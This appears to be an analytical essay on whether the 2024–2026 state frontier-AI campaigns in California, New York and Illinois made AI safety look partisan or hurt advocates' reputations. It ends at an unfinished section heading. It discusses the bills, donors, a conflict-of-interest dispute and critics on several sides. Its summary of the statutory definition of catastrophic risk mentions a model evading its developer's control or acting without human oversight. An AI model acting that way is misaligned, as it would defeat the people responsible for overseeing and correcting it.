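# Partisan and reputational costs of state-level AI safety campaigns

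## The state campaigns and how an issue comes to belong to a party

Between 2024 and 2026, advocates of rules against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence campaigned in American state legislatures. They lost one large fight in California, then won laws in California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats. These are the first American laws to bind the companies that build the most powerful AI models. But the campaigns for them may have made a concern that began without an obvious party look like a Democratic and coastal one. They may also have made the people who raised it easier to dismiss as "doomers", a hostile label for those who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

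### What the laws cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The state laws identify them mainly by the computing power used to train them. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall into this group.

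The same statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York and Illinois have since adopted the definition almost word for word.

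According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), state legislatures considered well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. The bills covered subjects such as companion chatbots and digital replicas of performers, and only a handful dealt with catastrophic risk.

### Why advocates went to the states

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when the first of these bills appeared in February 2024, and it still had not by December 2026. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, notes that states often legislate on technology when Congress stalls, as more than a dozen had done on privacy since 2018. Supporters of the California bill argued that the state should put guardrails on AI if Congress would not, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) in *The State of State AI Law*. Scott Wiener, the Democratic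 state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill, complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Yet Kohler reports that Wiener had also said he would welcome a strong federal law overriding the California one, which suggests that he saw the state route as a second choice.

Congress came closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing its own rules in their place. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Trahan is now revising a bipartisan federal bill.

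There were reasons unrelated to party to start in large Democratic states. Governor Gavin Newsom, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. Brookings adds that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states, so a rule in one big state tends to become the national rule. Illinois lawmakers later made a similar argument about customers. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports their estimate that California, New York and Illinois hold about 20% of the US population but roughly 40% of the US AI market. Democratic control was incidental to these reasons, though it probably made passage easier too.

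### Four bills and what became of them

SB 1047, Wiener's first attempt, was also the first state or national bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol and build in the means to shut a model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. Cloud-computing firms would have had to vet customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

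All four legislators behind SB 1047 were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). California also allows outside groups to officially sponsor bills, and SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists backers including large unions, Hollywood actors, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged the bill good on balance. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it, and two senior California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, publicly criticized it.

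The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected mainly that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, so a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

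That veto led to SB 53. Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote a pending bill to match the report. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee called the result "much narrower than its predecessor". The new bill dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the new liability. It mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, issue a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and protect employees who raise alarms. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill as well, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

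New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar path within a single year. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. BillTrack50 (2025) lists one Republican, Tony Palumbo, among the bill's many Democratic cosponsors in the Senate. Like SB 1047, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors say that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions to kill or weaken the bill.

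A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of the California wording. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it goes further than California's in a few respects, notably by creating a state oversight office, paid for by the large developers, with broad power to write rules.

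Illinois acted last and required somewhat more. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315, which passed with wide bipartisan support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's text closely but adds a yearly independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, and that a company could do so and still release something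 dangerous. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
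| Deadline to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
| Outcome | Veto, September 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Replaced by amendments | Law, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
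| Source | California Legislature | AGORA, MultiState | MultiState | MultiState | Illinois General Assembly, Dougherty |

The campaigns' demands shrank sharply after 2024 and have only partly recovered. Any hostility the SB 1047 fight provoked was toward a much tougher bill than those that became law.

### How party coding works

Party coding is the process by which voters and politicians come to see a position as belonging to one party. At first, few people know the issue. A voter who has never heard of a training threshold will still answer a pollster's question about AI safety, but will rely on general instincts, such as caution about new technology or dislike of regulation, that need not match party affiliation.

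Then some politicians take up the issue, often for local reasons. Wiener, for example, represents San Francisco, where much of the industry is based. If most of the politicians who act come from one party, their names on the bills and their presence at signing ceremonies become a party cue, a signal of what a party or its leaders support or oppose that people use to form their own views. A legislator in another state who has no time to study SB 53 can see who wrote it and guess whether to support it. Voters who know nothing about the bill can adopt the position of that legislator or the president.

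Positions harden after that. Politicians have votes and statements on the record, donors have picked sides, and changing one's mind starts to look like disloyalty. New evidence about AI would then persuade fewer people than it would have at the start.

Prominent supporters in the other party can delay an issue's becoming tied to one party, because partisans learn little from mixed signals. In June 2025 Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced a frontier AI bill with whistleblower protections and yearly audits, a year before Illinois enacted its own audit rule. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) described SB 315 to constituents in neutral terms. Trahan's article, by contrast, links the issue to one party, since its title presents AI rules as something Democrats are ready to write.

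Opponents can also be the first to tie an issue to a party. When a president attacks state AI laws, voters in the president's party get a cue to oppose them, no matter who wrote them. So even clear proof that AI safety has become a Democratic cause wouldn't show that the campaigns in Sacramento and Albany made it one.

### Three kinds of cost

People who say the state campaigns "politicized" AI safety may mean any of several harms, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

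A partisan cost means that support splits by party. The usual measure is the party gap, the share of Democrats who support something minus the share of Republicans who do. In an invented example, 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favor safety rules, a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap would grow to 20 points if Republican support fell to 60%, but also if Democratic support rose to 95% and Republican support stayed the same. A wider gap is therefore a warning, but the level of support in each party matters as much as the gap. Among lawmakers, the equivalent measure is the roll-call vote.

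The cause suffers regional harm when it looks like California's and New York's business, or like an attempt by those two states to write rules for everyone else. This overlaps with partisan harm but is distinct from it, since a Democrat from a rural district might resent Californian rules and a Republican from Orange County might not. Illinois helps a little because it is a Midwestern state, but it doesn't make the cause look less Democratic. A law from Michigan's Republicans would have helped with both problems.

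Reputational damage falls on the advocates. They may come to look alarmist, which is what "doomer" implies, or like paid representatives of a small network. That network is usually taken to be effective altruism, a movement for doing good by evidence and reasoning, whose donors funded much early work on AI risk. A critic could point out that Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both California bills. This is weak evidence, because groups that lose one year commonly return with a revised bill the next, and the unions and actors who backed SB 1047 don't fit that description well. Reputational damage can also occur without a partisan split. Kohler quotes Lofgren, a Democrat, as saying that SB 1047 focused on "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks".

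### Compared with what?

The cost of these campaigns is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and there are two sensible alternatives to compare against.

One possible baseline is a world with no state campaign. Opinion could have split along party lines there too. President Biden had already issued an executive order on AI, and SB 1047 adapted its computing threshold from that order, so the issue was associated with a Democratic president before California's legislature took it up. Trump's hostility to state AI laws also extended well beyond the bills on catastrophic risk. Anyone who simply compared polls from 2024 and 2026 would attribute the effects of all this to the state campaigns.

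In the other scenario, advocates ran much the same campaign but began it in Michigan or a solidly Republican state. This would have been legally possible. New York's act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, wherever their headquarters are, and another state could write its statute the same way. Leverage would have been a bigger obstacle, because a company can threaten to withhold a product from a small market more credibly than from California. Advocates would also have needed a Republican legislature willing to pass such a bill in 2024 or 2025. Lightner's bill suggests that some Republicans were interested, but not that a majority were.

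Estimates of the damage can depend heavily on what the state campaigns are compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the party gap on AI safety rules grew from 5 points to 20. If national politics alone would have pushed it to 18, the campaigns widened the gap by 2 points compared with no campaign. If starting in Republican states would have held it at 10, they widened it by 10 points compared with that approach. Someone who calls the damage trivial and someone who calls it serious could therefore both be right. Gains should be measured the same way, because a law that Congress or another state would have passed anyway is only a small gain.

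## The case that the state fights damaged the cause

Two groups with opposing aims make this case. Opponents of the rules think that SB 1047 and its successors were bad bills from a small, eccentric movement that deserved the backlash. Sympathetic critics share the movement's worry about catastrophic risk but think the campaigns used up credibility that the cause will need in Washington. Opponents benefit from saying that a campaign discredited itself, so the claim counts for more when a sympathetic critic makes it.

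The strongest version of the argument is roughly that AI safety did not clearly belong to either party in early 2024, and that advocates' choices then made it look partisan. They chose legislatures where they needed no Republican votes, defended their bill partly as insurance against a Republican president, and recruited allies from the organized left. They also turned out to depend heavily on a few rich donors with unusual beliefs. Most of these choices made sense in Sacramento, but a Republican watching from Texas or Washington could have concluded that AI safety was a Democratic project and that its leading advocates were strange.

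### Democrats in one-party capitals

Democrats wrote SB 1047 and all three of the laws that followed, in states that Democrats run. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, contrasted Sacramento with Washington in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the online magazine Pirate Wires. The US Senate had held forums with more than 150 people, from AI researchers and venture capitalists to teachers' unions, and its working group then largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation of models. Ball called Sacramento an "ideological monoculture" in "a de facto one-party state" and thought the advocates had met no comparable challenge there.

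Ball also accused Wiener of seeking a "Sacramento Effect," in which California's rules would spread across the country as European Union rules often spread abroad. He quoted an EU official who estimated that SB 1047 and two other California bills covered 70–80% of the EU's AI Act. Many Republicans would dislike a link to the EU even more than one to California.

This framing spread in 2025. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accused legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". They noted that these states produced almost a quarter of the AI bills then under consideration (which is roughly their share of the US population). Thierer testified that year at a congressional hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

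Democrats fought on both sides, which weakens the partisan half of this argument. Besides Pelosi, Lofgren and Newsom, Ball's own list of opponents includes Ro Khanna, another California Democrat in Congress. Thierer's testimony cites another Democratic governor, Jared Polis of Colorado, who asked Congress to override state AI laws, including Colorado's. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) called SB 1047 a bipartisan bill, and Senator Scott Wiener's office described the vote on SB 53 the same way, though a few Republican votes are enough for a bill to be called bipartisan. Republican legislators elsewhere did not avoid AI either. Fortune (2026) reports that states saw more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including from Republicans, but that count covers AI bills of every kind.

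So California Democrats sent a mixed party cue in 2024. The regional charge is stronger, because they were still Californians arguing about how the whole country should regulate AI.

### Insurance against a second Trump term

Critics can also point to what the bill's backers said about Donald Trump. In June 2024, when SB 1047 had passed the state Senate and was waiting in the Assembly, Quach (2024) reported in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, for the news site Semafor, that fear of a second Trump presidency lay behind the bill. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies building powerful models to test them for safety and share the results with the government. Wiener mainly argued that a statute would be harder to undo than an executive order, which any later president could change. He also said that "Donald Trump and his team [couldn't] care less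 about protecting the public" from AI.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, was more guarded. He told Quach that if Trump did take a strong stance against AI safety, "it maybe makes sense not to ally with" him.

Wiener's remark strongly supports the critics' case. Five months before an election, he presented his bill as protection against Trump, one of the two main candidates. Trump didn't yet have a fixed position on AI, and Quach notes that he had called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". If advocates hoped for Republican help later, the remark was a poor way to prepare for it.

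But Quach's article also includes much of the counterargument. Hendrycks called reducing AI risk a critical bipartisan issue, and the comment about not allying with Trump was conditional. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety, and Musk was then discussing an advisory role with Trump. Quach suggested that Musk might persuade Trump to take AI risk seriously. The headline's "driven by" also seems too strong, since Wiener's complaint that Congress wouldn't act applied no matter who won the election.

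Musk then endorsed the bill outright, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* on August 27, just before the legislature's final votes. Musk supported Trump's campaign, and Trump later chose him to lead a new Department of Government Efficiency. Scott Alexander, a blogger who favored the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Musk's endorsement excited him most. Opponents were presenting SB 1047 as the work of nanny-state Democrats, a label nobody could plausibly apply to Musk.

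Musk's support is the best single piece of evidence against this part of the critics' case, though it is only one businessman's endorsement and came six months into the fight. Wiener's remark was an unnecessary partisan cue, but few voters read Semafor's technology coverage, so any damage was probably limited to political professionals.

### Unions, actors and the left

Alexander's account of how the coalition formed relies on anonymous sources who supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety presumably supplied technical expertise, and the youth group Encode Justice brought activists. Economic Security California Action, part of what Alexander calls a generic progressive nonprofit, wanted a public computing cluster where academics could train models, and someone apparently struck a deal to put that and the other groups' requests into one bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined later. Alexander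 thought its letter to the governor sounded as if the union would back almost any law against AI, though people in show business showed more interest in extinction risk in a later open letter.

*What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, notes that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. In Ball's view, they supported the bill because it would hurt AI. Ball also quoted Rob Wiblin, a podcast host with links to effective altruism, who had asked whether people worried about extinction should now join a "popular front" behind an omnibus bill that would add rules on jobs, disinformation and AI ethics to SB 1047. Ball warned that if they joined, AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause".

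Ball thought such an alliance might even succeed politically. The warning was also friendlier than the Pirate Wires article. Ball called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress and urged it to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules.

Some of the bill's supporters did talk as Ball feared. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* presented the veto as a defeat for the people, and listed actors and unions beside scientists and AI workers in the losing coalition. Alexander reported with some pleasure that two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, had taken the bill's side, and that *Jacobin* had called the fight "capitalism versus humanity". Alexander thought this showed that people worried about AI catastrophe had earned respect on the left by standing up to large companies,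 but a Republican strategist could use the same coverage in an attack ad.

Alexander replied to Ball that allies don't have to agree on everything. Supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably, and the industry had fought it anyway, so he thought Ball needed to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly milder bill.

Later events support Ball on that point but not on the larger warning. SB 53 kept two of the three pieces Ball had suggested, transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and much of the industry tolerated it. California, New York and Illinois all passed narrow frontier laws rather than the broad "revenge" bill Ball feared.

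The alliance survived elsewhere, though. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and wants rules for frontier models, argues that safety groups have tied themselves to the partners they needed to defeat the moratorium. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Leicht fears that they will come to act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". But Leicht also says that this alliance stretches from Democratic insiders to the *Breitbart* right. An earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives Steve Bannon and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn much of the credit for carrying public opposition to the moratorium into the Senate. Such a coalition isn't left-wing, and the danger is that catastrophic risk becomes a minor item on a long list of complaints about technology. That would seriously harm the cause, but not by making it partisan.

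### The funders and the conflict-of-interest charge

The fight over SB 1047 also drew attention to who paid for the advocacy. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, funded the Center for AI Safety. It also reported that Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had mocked a list of effective altruist groups behind the bill. Ball put Open Philanthropy's grants to the center at nearly $10 million and wrote that the center had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name".

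Brian Chau, who headed a group called Alliance for the Future, focused mainly on the donors. In the newsletter From the New World, he wrote that the bill served the baseless fears of "unscientific Doomer billionaires". Another issue named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. A later issue defined AI safety as a fusion of effective altruism with older political interests that want to control AI.

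Supporters dispute that donors gave Wiener the idea. Nathan Calvin of the center's lobbying arm said that Wiener approached the sponsors for help after announcing an interest in such a bill, and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Ball traced the relationship further back, to Open Philanthropy's funding of the pro-housing movement, including $500,000 for a nonprofit that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. That's weak evidence about an AI bill, since Wiener had championed housing for years. Still, Alexander's friendly account begins with an ex-girlfriend who explained AI risk to a state senator, which suggests that the circle of people around the bill was small, though not that money bought anything.

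The most specific accusation was that Hendrycks had a financial interest in SB 1047, for which he had testified on July 2, 2024. On July 19, Brandon Gorrell pointed out in Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and had launched publicly three days earlier. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from the market that the bill's audit requirement would create.

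Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble an accountant's work, checking whether a company had done what it claimed, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Gorrell answered that auditors would need data, and that a tool like Gray Swan's could collect it. This seems right, since a company can sell products that help firms prepare for an audit without being the auditor. But Gorrell showed only that Hendrycks might benefit, not that the stake had influenced the bill. The magazine also had to correct a claim that a new state agency would choose the auditors.

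Six days after the article appeared, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up the whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047 and that its products would not be designed to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Hendrycks had already limited his financial interest elsewhere: TIME reported that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. (Alexander at first credited Hendrycks with giving away about $20 million of equity over the affair. A footnote corrects this: the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.)

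Hendrycks therefore had at least an apparent conflict of interest. He ended it quickly by divesting, but the coverage continued. Ball raised the conflict again in the next Pirate Wires article, which also mentioned the divestment, and Goldman (2024) raised it that November in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. An advocate who expected to be accused of serving a hidden interest would have done better to divest before testifying.

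The attacks on donors, however, presented the cause as fringe rather than Democratic. Chau called California a "playground of radical ideologies that both national parties reject", and after the veto From the New World stressed that the opposition had been bipartisan, naming Pelosi and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. This conflicts with the charge that AI safety was turning into an ordinary left-wing cause, though people who dislike the movement may make both charges.

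### What sympathetic critics regret

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thinks the campaign was too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalls advising friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. They settled for what Soares roughly describes as annual safety reports. Soares then noticed Republican Senator Ted Cruz warning that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance warning that it would entrench the established tech companies.

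Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as a way for incumbents to capture the regulation of a normal industry. On this account, asking for something as modest as paperwork made advocates who warned that everyone might die look dishonest, and a blunter campaign would have done less harm.

One of the friends who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the evidence fits both readings. The remarks he quotes from Cruz and Vance are about AI regulation in general, so they don't show that either man was reacting to SB 1047. A Republican who dislikes regulation could have said the same things if California had done nothing.

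Leicht has nearly the opposite complaint, because he worries about loud public campaigns. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he says that SB 1047 fixed the image of AI policy as a fight between safety advocates and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and that this image persists even though later disputes have followed other lines. Chau gives this some support in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, which argued that academics and companies had little reason to lobby legislators until SB 1047 gave them one. Kohler and Klaus attribute part of the uproar to drafting, since early versions threatened developers with perjury and used unfamiliar legal language that alarmed people who build on openly released models. Better drafting might have avoided some of that hostility, even in the same state and with the same party.

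Leicht also offers the most direct evidence that the advocates' reputation suffered among Republicans in power. In September 2025 he wrote that senior Trump administration officials were watching where AI safety money went, and readily dismissed much of the input they could link to the major funders. If so, the attention to donors reduced the advocates' influence. But Leicht names no officials and doesn't trace their suspicion to the state fights. He also says that Bankman-Fried's downfall had already badly damaged the field. That downfall came more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so some officials would probably have distrusted these donors even without the state fights.

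### What the view predicts

If the state fights did serious damage, Republican lawmakers should mostly vote against frontier AI bills. Votes on the later bills are a useful test because those bills required much less than SB 1047. A Republican who objected only to SB 1047's heavy requirements should have found SB 53 easier to accept, while one who had come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause would have voted no again.

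If the state fights damaged the cause, Republican voters' support for AI safety rules should also have fallen since early 2024, or at least be lower than it would otherwise have been. A wider party gap alone would not show this. The case would be stronger if the decline began before Trump attacked state AI laws.

If the reputational version of the argument is right, candidates whom opponents call doomers or tie to effective altruist money should win fewer votes than similar candidates who escape such attacks. A defeat alone would not show that the label was responsible, because these attacks usually come with a lot of advertising money.

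Finally, Republican sponsors for federal bills on catastrophic risk should become harder to find, and Republicans who had been open to such rules should back away. Their withdrawal would be especially strong evidence if they cited California, New York or the advocates' reputation as the reason.

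## The case that opponents and national politics drew the party line

Defenders of the state campaigns can argue that Wiener and the sponsors of his California bill entered a dispute that others had started. In their account, people in the tech industry were calling AI safety advocates a cult before any state had a bill. Donald Trump then made AI rules a partisan issue by attacking President Biden's, and the Trump White House later presented California's law as a blue-state scheme.

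The order of events rules out some causes, because a bill introduced in 2024 can't have caused a speech in 2023. For later events, the test is whether they would have happened even if no state had taken up catastrophic risk.

| Date | In the states | Among opponents and in national politics |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | Marc Andreessen attacks "AI risk" as a cult |
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline of a bill | |
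| October 2023 | | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| December 2023 | | Trump promises to cancel it |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| July 2024 | | The Republican platform repeats Trump's promise |
| August–September 2024 | The legislature passes SB 1047 and Newsom vetoes it | House Democrats from California ask for the veto |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI subpoenas Encode |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
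| October 2025 | | David Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering |
| November–December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | An order against state AI laws leaks, and Trump signs a revised version |

### "Doomer" and effective altruism in 2023

Before the argument about AI, people used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilization. The term spread to AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when well-known researchers and executives began to warn publicly about human extinction and their critics wanted a short reply. Some of those critics called themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) still described doomers and e/acc as the two camps in the debate.

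Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a fuller attack in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, three months before Wiener's outline. He described concern about AI risk as a cult and argued that the sincere believers were giving cover to executives who wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. The White House made much the same accusation in 2025.

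In November 2023, three months before SB 1047 was introduced, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the directors who voted to fire him had ties to effective altruism, and many people in the industry blamed the movement for the chaos.

The insult therefore arose without a state campaign, and in 2023 it wasn't partisan. The people using it were mostly investors and engineers who complained that the advocates were hysterical or self-interested, a charge they could make against a Republican as easily as a Democrat.

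The fight over SB 1047 did bring the word "doomer" to new listeners. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained to a member of Congress that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with science-fiction fears. He set existential risk aside as "not the focus of this legislation" and pointed to engineered pathogens and to cyberattacks on banks and the electric grid. This described the bill accurately, but it also suggests that by August 2024 the bill's author thought the label was worth avoiding.

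### Biden's order and Trump's promise

Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Trump said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The Daily Caller News Foundation placed the rally a few weeks before the Iowa caucus of January 15, 2024, so Trump had publicly opposed the main federal measure on AI safety before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In June 2024, about six months after Trump's promise, Wiener talked about insurance against a Trump presidency.

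The Republican Party (2024) adopted the promise in its platform that July. In the platform's two sentences on AI, the party pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. SB 1047 had passed the California Senate by then, but the pledge did not depend on the bill. Fortune (2024) traced the pledge to Trump's campaign speeches.

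Adam Thierer, who later accused blue states of imposing their will on the country, also blamed Washington at the time. The R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* quotes him as saying that Biden's order had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum in Congress. Thierer opposes most AI regulation and was still blaming a Democrat, so this is hardly a concession, but his account traces the politicization to the White House in October 2023.

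Andreessen's politics moved for similar reasons. He backed Trump in July 2024 and has accused the Biden administration of not wanting AI start-ups to exist, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. Andreessen Horowitz was also fighting SB 1047 that summer, but his complaint about start-ups was against Washington.

This part of the defense is incomplete, though, because Republicans came to oppose a catastrophic-risk policy without saying much about catastrophic risk. Trump's stated objections to Biden's order concerned censorship, ideology and innovation, but revoking it in January 2025 also ended its safety tests for powerful models. Trump had himself warned that AI was dangerous, and a Republican could applaud the repeal and still want rules to stop an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Advocates therefore had some room to win Republicans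 over.

### The Democrats who opposed SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, the most prominent politicians attacking SB 1047 were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticized the bill in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill, since it required companies to follow standards that nobody had yet written. She also warned that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for what other people did with them. She supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, but said the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs.

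A week later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. Wiener called it "very odd" in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, and said members of Congress had never before lobbied against one of his bills. Pelosi called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", and San Francisco Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, wanted more work done on it, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

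This opposition needed a state bill to oppose. But it showed Democrats divided, with Pelosi against the bill and Wiener for it, which should have made people slower to link the issue with one party. Several of the critics represented Silicon Valley, and Lofgren's letter called high-tech innovation the engine of California's prosperity. They were defending a local industry, as members of either party might.

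The same Democrats probably made the reputational damage worse. "Hypothetical existential risks" is a politer way of calling the bill's supporters doomers, and it came from people no one could credibly accuse of working for Trump. OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi in its own letter against the bill. Newsom was more careful, and wrote "I disagree" in his veto message in response to people who said there was no problem to solve.

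The Democrats' quarrel did not bring many Republicans over to the bill either. KQED reported that the bill cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee on a party-line vote. Legislators who dislike regulation can oppose a bill like this without any signal from their leaders.

Opponents in Sacramento had good reason to avoid a partisan argument, because they needed the support of Democratic legislators and a Democratic governor, and they still avoided one in 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links, and lists Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic power broker, among those who might persuade Newsom to veto SB 53. The blue-state argument was useful mainly in Washington, where Republicans now held power.

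### Sacks, Clark and "Blue states like California"

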